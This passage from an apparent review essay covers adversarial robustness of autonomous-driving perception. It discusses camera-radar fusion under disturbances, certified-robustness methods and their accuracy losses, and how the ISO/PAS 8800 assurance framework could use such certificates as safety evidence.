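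Another sensor could fill in missing camera labels, but only if the system is built to rely on it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar systems against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Even moderate camera disturbances severely degraded object detection and distance estimation, while the radar disturbances did less harm. The paper attributes this to designs that depend mainly on the camera and filter out doubtful radar readings. Radar in such a system is therefore a weak backup for the camera.

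### What a safety case needs

Reviews of driving research are fairly optimistic about certificates. In *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception* (2025), Yin, Zhao and Yan compare methods for images and laser scans by clean accuracy, certified accuracy and computing time. They find that randomized smoothing scales to large datasets with a loss of at most 12% in clean accuracy. They expect that certified systems with several sensors may reach certified accuracy above 60%, and recommend that future work reduce the number of noisy samples.

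These figures are less reassuring for segmentation. On Cityscapes, SegCertify loses 9 points in pixel accuracy, which is within the 12%, but 22 points in mIoU. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also discusses guarantees that hold only with high probability over random disturbances. It calls the resulting bounds loose and warns that real disturbances don't always follow the assumed distribution.

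The most relevant standard is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to its scope, the document describes properties that can support such a case but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO's August 2024 draft lists robust learning, unfamiliar data and uncertainty measurement among the topics of an annex on design measures.

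A certificate could serve as evidence in such an argument, but only for a requirement that someone has already derived. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the sources ISO/PAS 8800 gives for these requirements, which include the system's function, the safety requirements assigned to it, a definition of the inputs it will meet, and weaknesses found during operation. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that the document expects developers to analyse the safety of the whole system before they start on the AI part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document also assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver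 to take over.

To avoid hitting the distant pedestrian, the car has to notice them early enough to brake. The planner might therefore need at least 50 "person" pixels on that pedestrian in eight of ten consecutive images. A Lipschitz certificate restricted to the pedestrian's pixels can prove the 50-pixel condition for a test image under any attack of up to 0.1. The developer still has to justify the 50-pixel and eight-image thresholds and show that the test images represent the roads where the car will drive. The 0.1 limit is the hardest to defend because it reflects what can be certified for current networks, not any known limit on what an attacker can do.
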